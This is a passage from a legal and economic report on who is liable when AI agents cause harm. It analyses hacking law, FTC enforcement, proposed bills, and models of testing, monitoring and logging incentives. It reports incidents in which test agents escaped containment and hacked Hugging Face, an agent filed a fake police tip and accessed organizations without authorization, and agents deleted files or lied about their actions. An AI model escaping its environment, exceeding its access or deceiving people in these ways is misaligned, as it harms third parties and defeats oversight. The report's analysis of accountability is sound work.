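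Prosecutors might try to read "intentionally" broadly. Rutherford reports that Ilia Kolochenko, a cybersecurity lawyer at the security firm ImmuniWeb, thinks existing law already makes whoever deployed the agent liable. Kolochenko argues that agents assigned to security testing "almost certainly will" go rogue if their controls fall short. If he is right, a company that runs such a test with poor controls knows roughly what will happen, and tort law often treats a result as intended when someone knows it is substantially certain. But in 1986 Congress raised the CFAA's standard for unauthorized access from "knowingly" to "intentionally," partly to avoid punishing people who stumbled into someone else's files. A court that gave weight to this history would hesitate to convict a company whose agent escaped a test, even a badly run one.

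Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, made the same point to Hawley's subcommittee at the September hearing. Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* reports that Ohm does not think agents act independently of their creators. He was concerned that civil and criminal hacking laws are badly suited to incidents in which no human meant to hack. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) paraphrases him as saying that lawmakers wrote the intent standard for human perpetrators. A court can therefore reject the idea that an AI is a separate entity, as the *Moffatt* tribunal did, and still acquit the company.

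The intent requirement also blocks many civil suits, because the CFAA lets victims sue for damages only against someone who violated the act. The act also expressly rules out civil claims under it for negligent software design, which is close to what Hugging Face would want to allege. Ohm suggested amending the act so that people could sue developers and deployers directly when an agent commits a cyberattack.

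California's AB 316 doesn't solve this problem, because it doesn't change the plaintiff's burden of proof. When a claim requires proof of intent, the defendant can deny that intent without mentioning the AI's autonomy.

The CFAA works against a human attacker who uses an AI, because the attacker has the intent the act requires. Kurt Gaudette, of the industrial security company Dragos, told the subcommittee about one such attacker, whom a model had guided into the control network of a water facility. The act works poorly when a capable agent hacks without any person intending it. Such cases should become more common as companies give agents longer tasks and check on them less.

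Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has argued for punitive damages against developers, warned that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them. "And yet no one could be liable under current law," he told Bloomberg, according to Stanciuc. Anthropic's fake police tip shows that his warning also applies beyond hacking, since laws against false reports generally require that someone knew the report was false.

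Weil is probably right about criminal liability, but the warning is too broad if it covers all civil claims. Hugging Face would have a respectable negligence claim. OpenAI was testing models that could hack, and the purpose of an isolated test environment is to stop them from reaching outside systems, so it would be hard to call an escape unforeseeable. Hugging Face might still have trouble recovering the cost of investigating and rebuilding its systems, because a court might treat it as a purely economic loss. A company whose model escaped despite careful testing would also have a good defense. But every disclosure makes the next escape easier to foresee, so a developer whose model escapes in 2027 will have less of an excuse than OpenAI had in July.

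### The Federal Trade Commission's tool theory

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) doesn't have to prove intent to enforce Section 5 of the FTC Act, a consumer protection law that prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and its benefits do not outweigh that injury. It is deceptive if it misleads reasonable consumers about something important to them.

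Andrew Ferguson, the agency's chairman, has rejected the autonomy defense. At a Reuters event on September 25, 2026, he criticized people who describe AI agents as if they were human, which he saw as an attempt to protect companies from liability for what they caused. He said that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does, nobody responds, "Oh, what do we do about the tool?"

The Restatement treats an AI agent as a tool of its user, which defeats the argument that the agent is a separate entity. This theory fits the Hugging Face attack less well, because nobody told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. A tool that does something its user never asked for has malfunctioned, and its owner is not automatically at fault. Under the tool theory, OpenAI is the right defendant, but the FTC would still have to show what OpenAI did wrong.

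Ferguson had been much more protective of AI companies two years earlier. In 2024 the FTC settled with Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake consumer reviews. Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented, arguing that unfairness requires proof of substantial and unavoidable injury, and that the agency was stretching its power by penalizing a developer because other people could use a general-purpose tool to deceive. By the end of 2025, with Ferguson in charge, the FTC had vacated the order against Rytr.

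The two positions are compatible for the incidents of 2026. Rytr's customers would have been the ones posting fake reviews, and the FTC's case rested on what they might do. OpenAI was running its own agents, and they broke into a real company. The positions are harder to reconcile when a customer runs the agent. Suppose the accounting firm's agent needs a client's missing bank statements and breaks into the bank's servers to get them. If the FTC pursued the agent's developer, the developer could cite Ferguson's Rytr dissent and argue that it sold a general-purpose tool that someone else used. The tool analogy would support this argument, since the accounting firm gave the tool its instructions. The FTC could reply that the firm had not misused the agent, whereas a Rytr customer who posted fake reviews would have misused the writing tool. A court might accept that distinction, but Ferguson's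 remarks don't commit the agency to it.

The FTC has opened a formal investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and METR. According to Zweifel-Keegan, it reportedly focuses on safety controls for agents, the handling of consumer data, and incidents in which agents operated outside their test environments. In mid-October the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It has not announced charges against any of the three. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack and published the agent counts. Some evaluators may become less willing to help explain incidents if doing so puts them under investigation.

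Consumer protection law has limits that matter for deterrence:

- The FTC must show harm or deception affecting consumers. Exposed user data would qualify, but the cost to Hugging Face of repairing its own servers is a weaker basis.
- Victims cannot sue under the FTC Act, so a company whose systems an agent damages depends on the agency to act and may receive nothing.
- The agency generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. It usually obtains an order and seeks penalties if the company breaks it.

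Like the German injunctions against chatbots, this system makes a repeated violation much more expensive than a first one. That may be adequate for false advertising, but it is poorly suited to an agent that could do serious damage the first time it escapes.

Section 5 gives companies a strong reason to keep records. Ferguson said that "audit trails tell the real story," and Zweifel-Keegan concludes that businesses will need tamper-proof logs of who authorized a task, what the agent was allowed to do and what limits applied. The law also covers broken promises. On September 29, executives of leading AI companies signed a White House statement that commits them to developing technology safely and describes layers of controls and audits. President Donald Trump called it "morally binding." Zweifel-Keegan expects the FTC to hold companies to it, presumably on the theory that breaking a public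 safety promise is deceptive. This could discourage companies from making specific promises, since vague ones are harder to break.

### The administration's case for liability over rules

Ferguson thinks it is too early for new AI laws. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, go further and consider existing liability law more effective than new rules, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate." Trump has said the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand.

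The reasoning is the incentive argument familiar from AB 316, and Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) also makes it. A regulator has to know which precautions to require, whereas a company that expects to pay for harm can work out the cheapest way to prevent it. The argument is serious, but it assumes that the company expects to pay. The next section examines the economics behind it.

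For an unprompted hack, current law supports that assumption only in part. The Justice Department would normally use the CFAA, but its intent requirement is an obstacle. Negligence law is still available, and at the hearing Ohm, who wants Congress to act, praised state tort law as flexible enough to apply old principles to new situations. He and the administration therefore disagree mainly about whether civil courts are enough. Eastland's legal experts doubt that existing cybersecurity and product liability laws are strong enough, and note that few precedents establish how careful developers must be. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Bloomberg that it is unsettled whether users share responsibility for what they instruct models to do.

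On October 9, after Anthropic disclosed the fake police tip, Trump's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, also declared that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. It threatened unspecified consequences. Nine days earlier, at the Senate hearing, Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, had complained that the industry has no mandatory reporting of rogue models. A reporting duty would help a liability system, because victims can't sue over an attack they can't trace. But a vague warning is much weaker than a statute, and a company that discloses an incident gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it.

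### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on October 1, 2026, according to Targeted News Service. As 葉 describes it, the bill would amend the hacking law, the CFAA, and make both operators and developers criminally and civilly liable, but under different standards.

An operator, roughly what this report calls a deployer, would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage or loss. A developer would be liable if it knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack but failed to put reasonable safeguards against it in place. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases, including for attempts and conspiracies.

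"Should have known" is a negligence standard. Roll Call, reporting on Hawley's plans just before the announcement, described a standard that is harder for prosecutors to meet, under which AI firms would be liable for "reckless design" and users for "reckless deployment." Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk. The difference could change what developers do, because under a recklessness standard, a developer that never tests whether its agent can hack may be able to say it was unaware of the risk. Under the "should have known" standard, being unaware is no protection if a reasonable developer would have run the test. Stanciuc's summary, that developers would be liable for failing to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills, is closer to the "should have known" standard.

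The developer standard would remove most of the dispute about intent in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI was developing advanced models and could hardly deny knowing that they might be able to hack. The main question would be whether its safeguards were reasonable. OpenAI would point to the isolated environment, and prosecutors would point to the four days the agents spent on the internet unchecked. A developer that wanted to avoid prosecution would therefore contain its tests better and watch them closely enough to stop an escape within minutes.

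The operator standard gives a worse incentive, at least in 葉's version. If the accounting firm's agent breaks into the bank, the firm is liable only if it knew what the agent would do. The firm is therefore safer in court if it never reads its agent's logs, since it might notice earlier attempts to get around access restrictions and gain the knowledge that makes it liable. Adding "or should have known" to the standard would fix this, but it would also expose small businesses to liability when they bought an agent in good faith and have little ability to judge it. Under the bill as described, operators can still use the autonomy defense by claiming they didn't know what the agent would do, and the more surprising the agent's behavior, the more believable that claim is.

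Supporters expect the threat of punishment to change companies' priorities. 葉 reports Hawley's view that the bill would make AI firms pay more attention to product safety, and Murphy's that executives could go to jail. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes several senators of both parties making the same argument. Personal punishment could deter an executive whose company can easily afford damages, but it is also the most contestable part of the proposal. Federal law seldom punishes mere carelessness as a crime, with exceptions such as misdemeanor charges against executives who fail to prevent violations of food and drug law. If the "should have known" standard applies to criminal cases, an executive could be convicted over an attack that nobody at the company wanted or foresaw, because a jury later found the safeguards inadequate.

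Other objections are more political. Most of Hawley's fellow Republicans on the subcommittee stressed competition with China, and Joni Ernst of Iowa said the country must keep innovating to avoid falling behind. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined an invitation to testify. A spokesperson told Roll Call that the company was working with Congress on legislation that "materially raises the safety bar," but took no position on the bill.

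Users can run models with downloadable weights on their own hardware and remove the safety restrictions. Their developers would argue that they had installed reasonable safeguards and someone else removed them. Prosecutors could answer that a safeguard anyone can remove was never reasonable. If a court agreed, releasing any capable model this way would be risky. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban such models, arguing that they strengthen defenses and increase transparency.

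The bill covers only hacking, so it would apply to the Hugging Face attack and to Anthropic's unauthorized access to three organizations, but probably not to the fake police tip or the deleted invoices. Reports conflict on whether the senators have introduced it. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported on October 1 that they had, while LaCasse wrote a day later that they had announced plans to introduce it.

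### The CLAIM Act

On October 7, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act (Targeted News Service). According to Stanciuc, it would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, adds that it would make it easier for third parties, such as the accounting firm's client, to sue developers.

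The draft therefore requires no particular mental state, so a developer could be liable even if its engineers were astonished by what the agent did. TechNet complained that AB 316 risked imposing strict liability, and that complaint would be accurate for this draft. Even under strict liability, a defendant can normally argue that its product did not cause the harm, and often that the victim was partly at fault. These would be the developer's main remaining defenses, unless the final text changes the usual rules.

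The two bills reward different precautions. Under the Hawley–Murphy bill, a developer avoids liability if its safeguards are reasonable, so it has reason to adopt safeguards that courts and prosecutors are likely to accept, such as isolated test environments and limits on hacking skills, but less reason to go further. Under the CLAIM Act, no precaution rules out a lawsuit, but every precaution that prevents harm saves the developer money, including ones no court has considered. The developer also gains by not releasing an agent it can't make safe.

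The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group that has drafted a strict liability bill for states, argues for this approach. It says victims can't prove carelessness when information about design, training and safety decisions stays inside a few laboratories. It compares developing the most advanced AI to blasting and storing explosives, which remain dangerous even with safeguards. It also objects that developers use contracts to shift liability to smaller companies that can't test or fix the model. The argument about evidence is the strongest, but disclosure rules and presumptions like the EU's could ease that problem without making careful developers pay. The comparison with explosives works for agents that can hack, but much less well for an agent that books meetings.

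Strict liability for developers can also make customers less careful. If the accounting firm gives its agent the password to every client's bank account and ignores a week of warnings, the developer may have to pay for a loss that the firm could have prevented far more easily. Letting the developer recover part of the money from the firm would preserve the firm's incentive to be careful. Otherwise, customers would have less reason to restrict their agents, and developers would have to restrict them for everyone or charge more.

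Ohm's proposal is narrower, with strict liability for developers and deployers only when a cyber incident involving AI leads to death or serious physical injury. That would cover an agent that shut down a hospital's emergency room, one of Hawley's examples, but not the attack on Hugging Face, for which Ohm would rely on the new right to sue. Strict liability is easier to defend when limited to such severe harm, because the people harmed usually had no dealings with the AI company and no chance to protect themselves. But most agent failures, which cause losses of money and data, would remain subject to fault-based rules.

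The administration's preference for existing law would be an obstacle to both proposals, and Trahan released the CLAIM Act only as a discussion draft. In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, dated December 2, Rossini (2026) still found essential gaps in liability for AI agents, especially for model developers.

Some agents may fall outside both proposals in practice. P.A. Lopez, founder of the AI Rights Institute, argues in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* (2026) that corporate liability does not cover agents with no owner. OpenAI identified itself within days of Hugging Face's announcement. If the attack had come from copies of a freely downloaded model running on rented servers under a false name, Hugging Face might never have found an operator to sue, and the developer would have had a much better argument that the agents were not its own. Lopez calls for an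 AI credit system in response.

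## Economic models: how barring the defense changes testing, monitoring and deployment

Scott Bessent's preference for liability over new rules and the incentive argument for AB 316 both rest on the idea that a company that expects to pay for harm will spend money to prevent it. Economists have had a formal model of this since the 1970s. Applied to the autonomy defense, the model shows fairly precisely how often the defense would have to succeed before a firm cut its precautions, and which decisions a ban would not change.

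### Care and the chance of escaping liability

Steven Shavell's survey *Liability for Accidents* (2005) sets out the standard model. A firm spends x on care. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, but each extra dollar of care reduces it by less than the one before. An accident causes a loss of L. Society bears both the cost of care and the expected losses, so the best level of care minimizes x + p(x)L. That level usually leaves some risk, because at some point another precaution costs more than the harm it prevents.

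Under strict liability, the firm pays for its precautions and for every accident. Its expected cost is therefore the same as society's, x + p(x)L, so it chooses the level of care that is best for society. Under negligence, a court sets a standard of due care, and the firm pays for accidents only if it falls short. If that standard is the level best for society, the firm meets it, because doing so is cheaper than taking less care and paying for accidents. Shavell credits both results to work published by Brown in 1973.

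Now suppose the autonomy defense succeeds with probability d. A strictly liable firm pays damages only when the defense fails, so it minimizes x + (1 − d)p(x)L. Victims bear the rest of the loss, and the firm takes too little care. The same is true if the case settles before trial, since a plaintiff with an 80% chance of losing will accept far less than the full loss. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI agents and concludes that a party that bears none of a loss invests too little in preventing it.

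### A worked example

Suppose a company wants to deploy an AI agent that could cause outsiders a loss of $1,000,000. It can take no precautions, test the agent before launch, test it and also monitor it while it runs, or do both and have a person approve its important actions. The figures below are invented and apply to one deployment, in which the company alone controls all the precautions and can afford the damages.

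| Precautions | Cost of care | Chance of accident | Total cost to society | Firm's cost under strict liability, d = 50% | Firm's cost under strict liability, d = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 10% | $100,000 | $50,000 | $20,000 |
| Testing | $20,000 | 5% | $70,000 | $45,000 | $30,000 |
| Testing and monitoring | $45,000 | 1% | $55,000 | $50,000 | $47,000 |
| Testing, monitoring and human approval | $80,000 | 0.5% | $85,000 | $82,500 | $81,000 |

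Testing plus monitoring is best for society, at $55,000. Human approval would cost another $35,000 and prevent only $5,000 of expected harm. This assumes that a human reviewer catches only half of the remaining accidents, which may be realistic because people tend to go along with what software tells them. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites an experiment in which this tendency accounted for 45.5% of the errors that 40 clinicians made when reading knee scans with AI assistance.

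If the defense never works, a strictly liable firm chooses testing plus monitoring and bears the whole $55,000 cost. If it works half the time, testing alone is cheapest for the firm, at $45,000. If it works 80% of the time, taking no precautions is cheapest. The firm then expects to pay $20,000, and its victims expect $80,000 in unreimbursed losses.

The firm stops monitoring only when the defense's success rate, d, exceeds 37.5%, and stops testing only when d exceeds 60%. A firm that could adjust its spending on care a dollar at a time would cut back a little even at low values of d, but real precautions are often all-or-nothing, such as hiring a monitoring team.

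The defense weakens basic precautions less when the possible loss is large, provided the firm could pay for it. If an accident would cost $10,000,000, human approval becomes worthwhile for society. A strictly liable firm with an 80% chance of escaping liability would skip that approval but still test and monitor.

### The same firm under negligence

Most claims about AI agents are for negligence, so a court has to decide what due care requires. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) mentions a formula some scholars use, under which a defendant is negligent if the probability of harm times its size exceeds the burden of avoiding it. A court could apply this formula to one precaution at a time. Adding monitoring costs $25,000 and prevents $40,000 of expected harm, so leaving it out is negligent. Leaving out human approval is not negligent, so due care consists of testing and monitoring.

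In the same paper's model, the court should weigh the cost of the missing precaution against the harm it would have prevented. According to the paper, developers are likely to argue that AI agents are so useful that even large risks are small by comparison. In the model, those benefits don't justify a failure to monitor an agent, because developers can monitor it without giving them up.

| Precautions | Firm's cost under negligence, d = 0 | Firm's cost under negligence, d = 80% |
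|---|---|---|
| None | $100,000 | $20,000 |
| Testing | $70,000 | $30,000 |
| Testing and monitoring (due care) | $45,000 | $45,000 |
| Testing, monitoring and human approval | $80,000 | $80,000 |

Under negligence, the firm takes due care without the defense, but again takes no precautions if the defense works 80% of the time. Only careless firms benefit from the defense, because a careful firm wouldn't be liable anyway.

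Negligence preserves the firm's incentive to take care somewhat better than strict liability does as the defense succeeds more often. Under negligence, the firm keeps taking due care until the defense succeeds 50% of the time, compared with 37.5% under strict liability. This is because a firm that meets the negligence standard avoids all liability, which is a larger reward than having fewer accidents to pay for.

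These thresholds quantify the earlier doubts about how much AB 316 changes. If firms' lawyers gave the defense a 10% chance of success, barring it changes nothing in this example under either rule. The ban helps only if firms thought the defense was quite likely to work, or expected it to delay payment long enough to have a similar effect.

The ban may also fail to reduce d to zero, because defendants can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable. If the autonomy defense would have succeeded 80% of the time and a firm expects the unforeseeability argument to succeed 70% of the time, the firm still takes no precautions. If it expects that argument to succeed only 20% of the time, it tests and monitors.

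Courts can also set the wrong standard, which is likely with a technology this new. If a court requires human approval in addition to testing and monitoring, a firm that complies pays $80,000, while one that only tests and monitors pays $55,000, including damages for its occasional accidents. The firm therefore only tests and monitors, as it would under strict liability. If the court requires only testing, the firm tests, owes no damages and never monitors. In this example, a standard that is too lax does more harm than one that is too strict. Shavell notes that uncertainty about the standard can lead firms to take excessive care, because a little extra care makes them less likely to be found liable. That wouldn't happen here, because human approval costs far more than the liability it could avoid.

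Courts can't observe some precautions. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror, and the equivalent for an AI agent might be how closely an engineer reads the monitoring system's alerts. Courts therefore can't include these precautions in the standard of care, so negligence gives the firm no reason to make sure the alerts are read closely. Strict liability does, because the firm pays for the accidents that inattention causes.

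### A defense that works only for unsupervised agents

So far we have assumed that the defense works equally well whatever the firm did. That is probably unrealistic, because the defense sounds better the less a firm supervises its agent. A firm that was watching its agent and could have stopped it will struggle to persuade a court that the agent acted on its own.

Suppose the defense succeeds 80% of the time for an unmonitored agent and never for a monitored one. Under strict liability, a tested and monitored agent costs the firm $55,000, while an agent with no precautions costs it $20,000. The firm saves $35,000 by skipping testing and monitoring, but the total cost to society rises from $55,000 to $100,000. A negligence rule doesn't remove this incentive, because the tested and monitored agent would cost the firm $45,000, still more than $20,000.

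Under this version of the defense, a strictly liable firm stops monitoring once the defense succeeds more than 30% of the time, compared with 37.5% when monitored agents also qualify. That is a good reason to bar the defense outright instead of letting judges weigh it case by case, because a judge who sympathized with companies that had little control over their agents would be rewarding them for giving up control.

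An exemption that depends on human involvement can create the opposite problem by encouraging firms to exaggerate that involvement. *Humanwashing* (2026) describes a regulation that excluded systems in which a human played a role, which gave companies an incentive to claim a "human in the loop" without explaining what the human did. A rule that rewards either the presence or the absence of supervision gives firms a reason to make their systems look more or less supervised than they are. A flat ban on the autonomy defense avoids this because it applies whether or not an agent is supervised.

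### How many agents the firm deploys

A firm also chooses its activity level, meaning how many agents it deploys and how many tasks it gives them. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, showed that strict liability and negligence can lead to different activity levels even when both lead to the same care. Under negligence, a driver who takes due care but still hits a pedestrian owes nothing, and so has no reason to consider the risk to pedestrians when deciding whether to drive. Under strict liability, each trip adds to the driver's expected costs, so the driver goes only when the trip is worth it.

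Suppose the deployment in the example would earn the firm $50,000 before the cost of care and damages. A careful firm spends $45,000 on testing and monitoring. Under negligence, it owes nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it deploys and makes $5,000. Under strict liability, it also expects to pay $10,000 in damages, so it would lose $5,000 and doesn't deploy. Strict liability leads to the better outcome for society, because the deployment costs $55,000 in total and is worth only $50,000.

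Barring the autonomy defense therefore reduces excessive deployment of AI agents but doesn't eliminate it by itself. With the defense at 80%, a firm takes no precautions and launches any agent that earns more than $20,000. Barring the defense under a negligence rule raises that threshold to $45,000, which prevents many of the least worthwhile deployments. The right threshold is $55,000, which only strict liability achieves.

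The remaining gap equals the expected harm that proper care doesn't prevent, which is $10,000 per deployment. A company that ran 10,000 such agents, all carefully tested and monitored, would expect 100 accidents and $100 million in losses, and would owe nothing under negligence. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk to third parties. On Shavell's analysis, negligence can still produce the right precautions, but it leads to too many deployments, and the excess grows with the risk that care can't remove.

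In principle, a court could find a firm negligent for deploying the agent at all. But Shavell observes that courts mostly judge how carefully people do things and not how often, perhaps because the right amount is hard to work out. To decide how often a firm should deploy an AI agent, a judge would need to know what each deployment was worth to the business.

If a developer sells the agent instead of running it, strict liability reduces its use by raising its price. Shavell gives the case of careful taxi drivers, whose fares under negligence don't include the cost of the accidents they still cause, so people take too many taxis. Strict liability would add about $10,000 to the price of the agent in the example, and customers who valued it at less than the full cost would stop buying it.

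When the victims are the developer's own customers, the developer's incentive to take care also depends on what they know about the risk. Customers who can judge the risk of each product will pay more for a safer one, so the developer has a reason to take care even without liability. If they know only the average risk of all such products, no single developer can charge more for being careful, and liability is needed to create the incentive. If they underestimate even the average, they buy too much under negligence, whereas under strict liability the price includes the risk whether or not they understand it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models an AI supplier that has no liability for accidents, but whose business customers are willing to pay for extra safety training because they bear the costs of accidents. Customers' willingness to pay for safety doesn't protect the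 accounting firm's client, who never chose the agent or saw its price.

Strict liability isn't clearly better, for two reasons. First, the calculation counts only the firm's earnings as the benefit of deployment. If the agent in the example also gave other people $20,000 of benefits that the firm couldn't charge for, such as published research, the deployment would benefit society overall, but strict liability would stop it. Second, victims can sometimes reduce their own losses. A company like Hugging Face can secure its servers, but it has less reason to do so if someone else pays for every break-in. Courts can restore some of that incentive by reducing or refusing damages to careless victims. But Shavell proved that no liability rule based only on the parties' care and the harm can give both sides the right activity level, because each would have to bear the entire loss.

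Courts are also likely to resist strict liability as AI agents spread. They generally impose it only on activities that are both dangerous and uncommon, a restriction that Shavell (2018) considers an error in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*. Under this restriction, the case for strict liability would look weaker to a judge as companies deployed more AI agents, even though the activity level would matter more.

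### When a test becomes evidence

Testing produces information as well as safety, though the worked example includes only the safety. Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, studied how liability affects a firm's willingness to find out how dangerous its activity is. According to the summary of this work in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014), strict liability gives the firm the right incentive, because it will pay for the harm whether or not it knew about the danger, so knowing can only help. Under negligence, the incentive depends on the details of the rule. A related 1992 paper by Louis Kaplow and Shavell found that negligence can even make firms investigate too much, because a firm that learns what due care requires and meets that standard escapes all liability.

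Bajtelsmit and Thistle's model assumes that courts work perfectly. In practice, plaintiffs have to prove what the company could have foreseen, and its own test report may be the best proof they can get. In American lawsuits, each side can make the other hand over relevant documents before trial, a process called discovery. *Operational Agency* treats a developer's logs and internal risk assessments as evidence that it could foresee the harm.

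The example can show when this is enough to discourage testing. The negligence rule still applies, but the firm now chooses only between testing and doing nothing, with monitoring left aside. If a firm that never tested can persuade a court with probability f that the accident was unforeseeable, it expects to pay (1 − f) × $100,000. A firm that tested can't win on this point because its report describes the danger. It spends $20,000 on testing and expects to pay $50,000 in damages, for a total of $70,000. Testing therefore saves money only if f is below 30%. Even a free test that halves the risk of an accident isn't worth running if the untested firm would escape liability more than half the time. If the report couldn't be used as evidence and both firms had the same chance of winning on foreseeability, testing would save money for any f below 60%.

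The problem is smaller if the firm can fix what it finds. Once monitoring is available, a firm can test, add monitoring for another $25,000, and owe nothing because it has met the standard of care. This costs $45,000 in total, so the firm prefers not to test only if f is above 55%. Testing is much less attractive if it reveals a danger that is expensive or impossible to remove. A developer that finds its agent deletes the wrong folders can add a trash folder. But if the test shows that the agent occasionally lies about what it has done, and nobody knows how to train that out, the developer has a document that will make a jury ask why it released the agent at all.

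Barring the autonomy defense can strengthen this disincentive. Suppose f is 60%, and that before the ban the autonomy defense would also have succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the foreseeability argument. Before the ban, an untested firm expects to pay $8,000 and a firm that only tests expects to pay $30,000, so testing leaves the firm $22,000 worse off. After the ban, the untested firm expects to pay $40,000 and the firm that only tests $70,000, so testing leaves the firm $30,000 worse off. The gap grows because the ban increases both the expected liability from accidents and the extra liability that test evidence creates.

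But the ban also makes the fully careful option, testing plus monitoring, much more attractive. Its cost stays at $45,000, but the extra cost over doing nothing falls from $37,000 to $5,000. A ban that leaves the foreseeability argument in place may therefore divide firms into those that find and fix problems and those that prefer not to look for them.

How much of this happens depends on f, which companies may overestimate. Monroy warns in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may treat unexpected behavior by an AI as foreseeable evidence of inadequate safeguards, and recommends that companies document their risk controls. If jurors do reason this way, saying "we never tested for that" will sound like an admission of fault, and companies will lose most of the benefit of not knowing about a risk.

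A company benefits more from not knowing what its AI does when a claim requires proof of actual knowledge or recklessness, as with the operator standard reported for the Hawley–Murphy bill. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) points out that a company facing such a standard might avoid liability by not inquiring into what its model says or why.

Insurance can give firms another reason not to investigate their risks. In Bajtelsmit and Thistle's model, a firm doesn't know whether its activity would cause large or small losses, but it can find out for free. Insurers set premiums based on what they know. A firm that stays ignorant pays an average premium, while one that investigates may learn that its losses would be large and have to pay more. A firm that dislikes risk may therefore turn down free information, under strict liability as well as under negligence. But the information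 would also help it decide how much care to take, so whether it investigates depends on which effect is larger.

### Logs and monitoring records

Strict liability makes evidence of what the developer knew before the accident, such as a test report, unimportant. The victim still needs evidence of what happened and whose agent did it, which a log can provide.

In *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, Arlen and Kraakman (1997) analyze a similar difficulty with employees who break the law. They distinguish preventive measures, which make wrongdoing harder without affecting the chance that the authorities catch it, from policing measures such as monitoring, investigating and reporting, which make it more likely that someone is punished. Strict liability works well for preventive measures, because the firm knows best which ones are worth the money. It works badly for policing measures, because they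 reduce the number of violations but also increase the chance that the firm pays for those that still occur. If the second effect is large enough, the firm avoids monitoring altogether.

For an AI agent, limiting its permissions is mostly a preventive measure and keeping logs is mostly a policing measure. The analogy with employees is imperfect because logs deter employees partly through fear of being caught, and there is little reason to expect that of today's agents. Logs still let engineers find out what went wrong and fix it, but without that deterrent effect they benefit the firm less, and the risk of self-incrimination is relatively larger.

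Suppose the firm in the example already tests and monitors under strict liability, so that its expected harm is $10,000. Keeping complete logs would cost $1,000 and help engineers cut the chance of an accident from 1% to 0.8%. This would reduce expected harm by $2,000, so the logs would benefit society more than they cost. But suppose that without logs, victims can prove which company's agent hurt them only half the time. The firm then expects to pay $5,000 in damages without logs and $9,000 with them ($8,000 in damages plus $1,000 for the logs), so it doesn't keep them. Barring the autonomy defense doesn't change this, because victims would still have to prove whose agent hurt them.

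Negligence gives careful firms a stronger reason to keep logs than strict liability does. A company that limited its agent's permissions and answered every alert can use the records to show that it met the standard of care. Under strict liability, the company might use the same records to show that its agent didn't cause the loss, but if the agent did cause it, proof of care is no excuse. A careless firm has a reason not to keep logs under either rule, so courts might reasonably be suspicious of a company with no records.

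### Rules that make ignorance expensive

One remedy for missing tests is a duty to test, which treats the failure to run a reasonable test as negligence in itself. A "should have known" standard works in much the same way. *Operational Agency* draws on an old case about a tugboat operator that had failed to acquire the means of learning about a danger, and argues that a developer that ignores warning signs it already has is in an even weaker position. In the example, a duty to test reduces f to zero for a firm that skipped the test. Doing nothing then costs the firm $100,000, testing alone costs $70,000, and testing plus monitoring costs $45,000, so the firm takes full care.

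Courts can enforce a duty to test only for tests they know about. A company may run every test on an industry checklist but avoid open-ended experiments that could turn up something new. These experiments may matter most for agents whose failures nobody has seen before. Strict liability gives the company more reason to run them because it also pays for harm from dangers it hasn't discovered.

The natural remedy for missing logs is an adverse inference, the kind of rule Yao favors, in which the court assumes the records would have supported the victim. If the court in the example presumes that the firm's agent was responsible whenever logs are missing, the firm expects to pay $10,000 without logs and $9,000 with them, so it keeps logs. The presumption works only if the victim has some idea whom to sue. It would help a client who knows which firm's agent handled the files, but not a company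 attacked by an anonymous agent.

American courts generally draw an adverse inference when a party destroys evidence that it had a duty to preserve. That rule doesn't cover a company that never recorded anything, unless a law or contract required it to keep records. The EU directive's presumption of a defect is similarly limited because it applies only if another law requires the logs. According to Bauer, the EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for the main group of high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, and for AI in certain regulated products to August 2028.

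Arlen and Kraakman prefer to combine high penalties with reductions for firms that monitor, investigate and report. A firm that does all three would still owe damages equal to the harm divided by the probability of detection, so that it keeps paying for the harm its business causes. In the logging example, victims can prove a firm without logs responsible only half the time. A court could therefore award $2,000,000 against that firm and $1,000,000 against a firm with complete logs. The expected costs are again $10,000 without logs and $9,000 with them. The court wouldn't have to guess what the missing records contained, but ordinary tort damages compensate victims for their actual loss, so a legislature would probably have to authorize the higher award.

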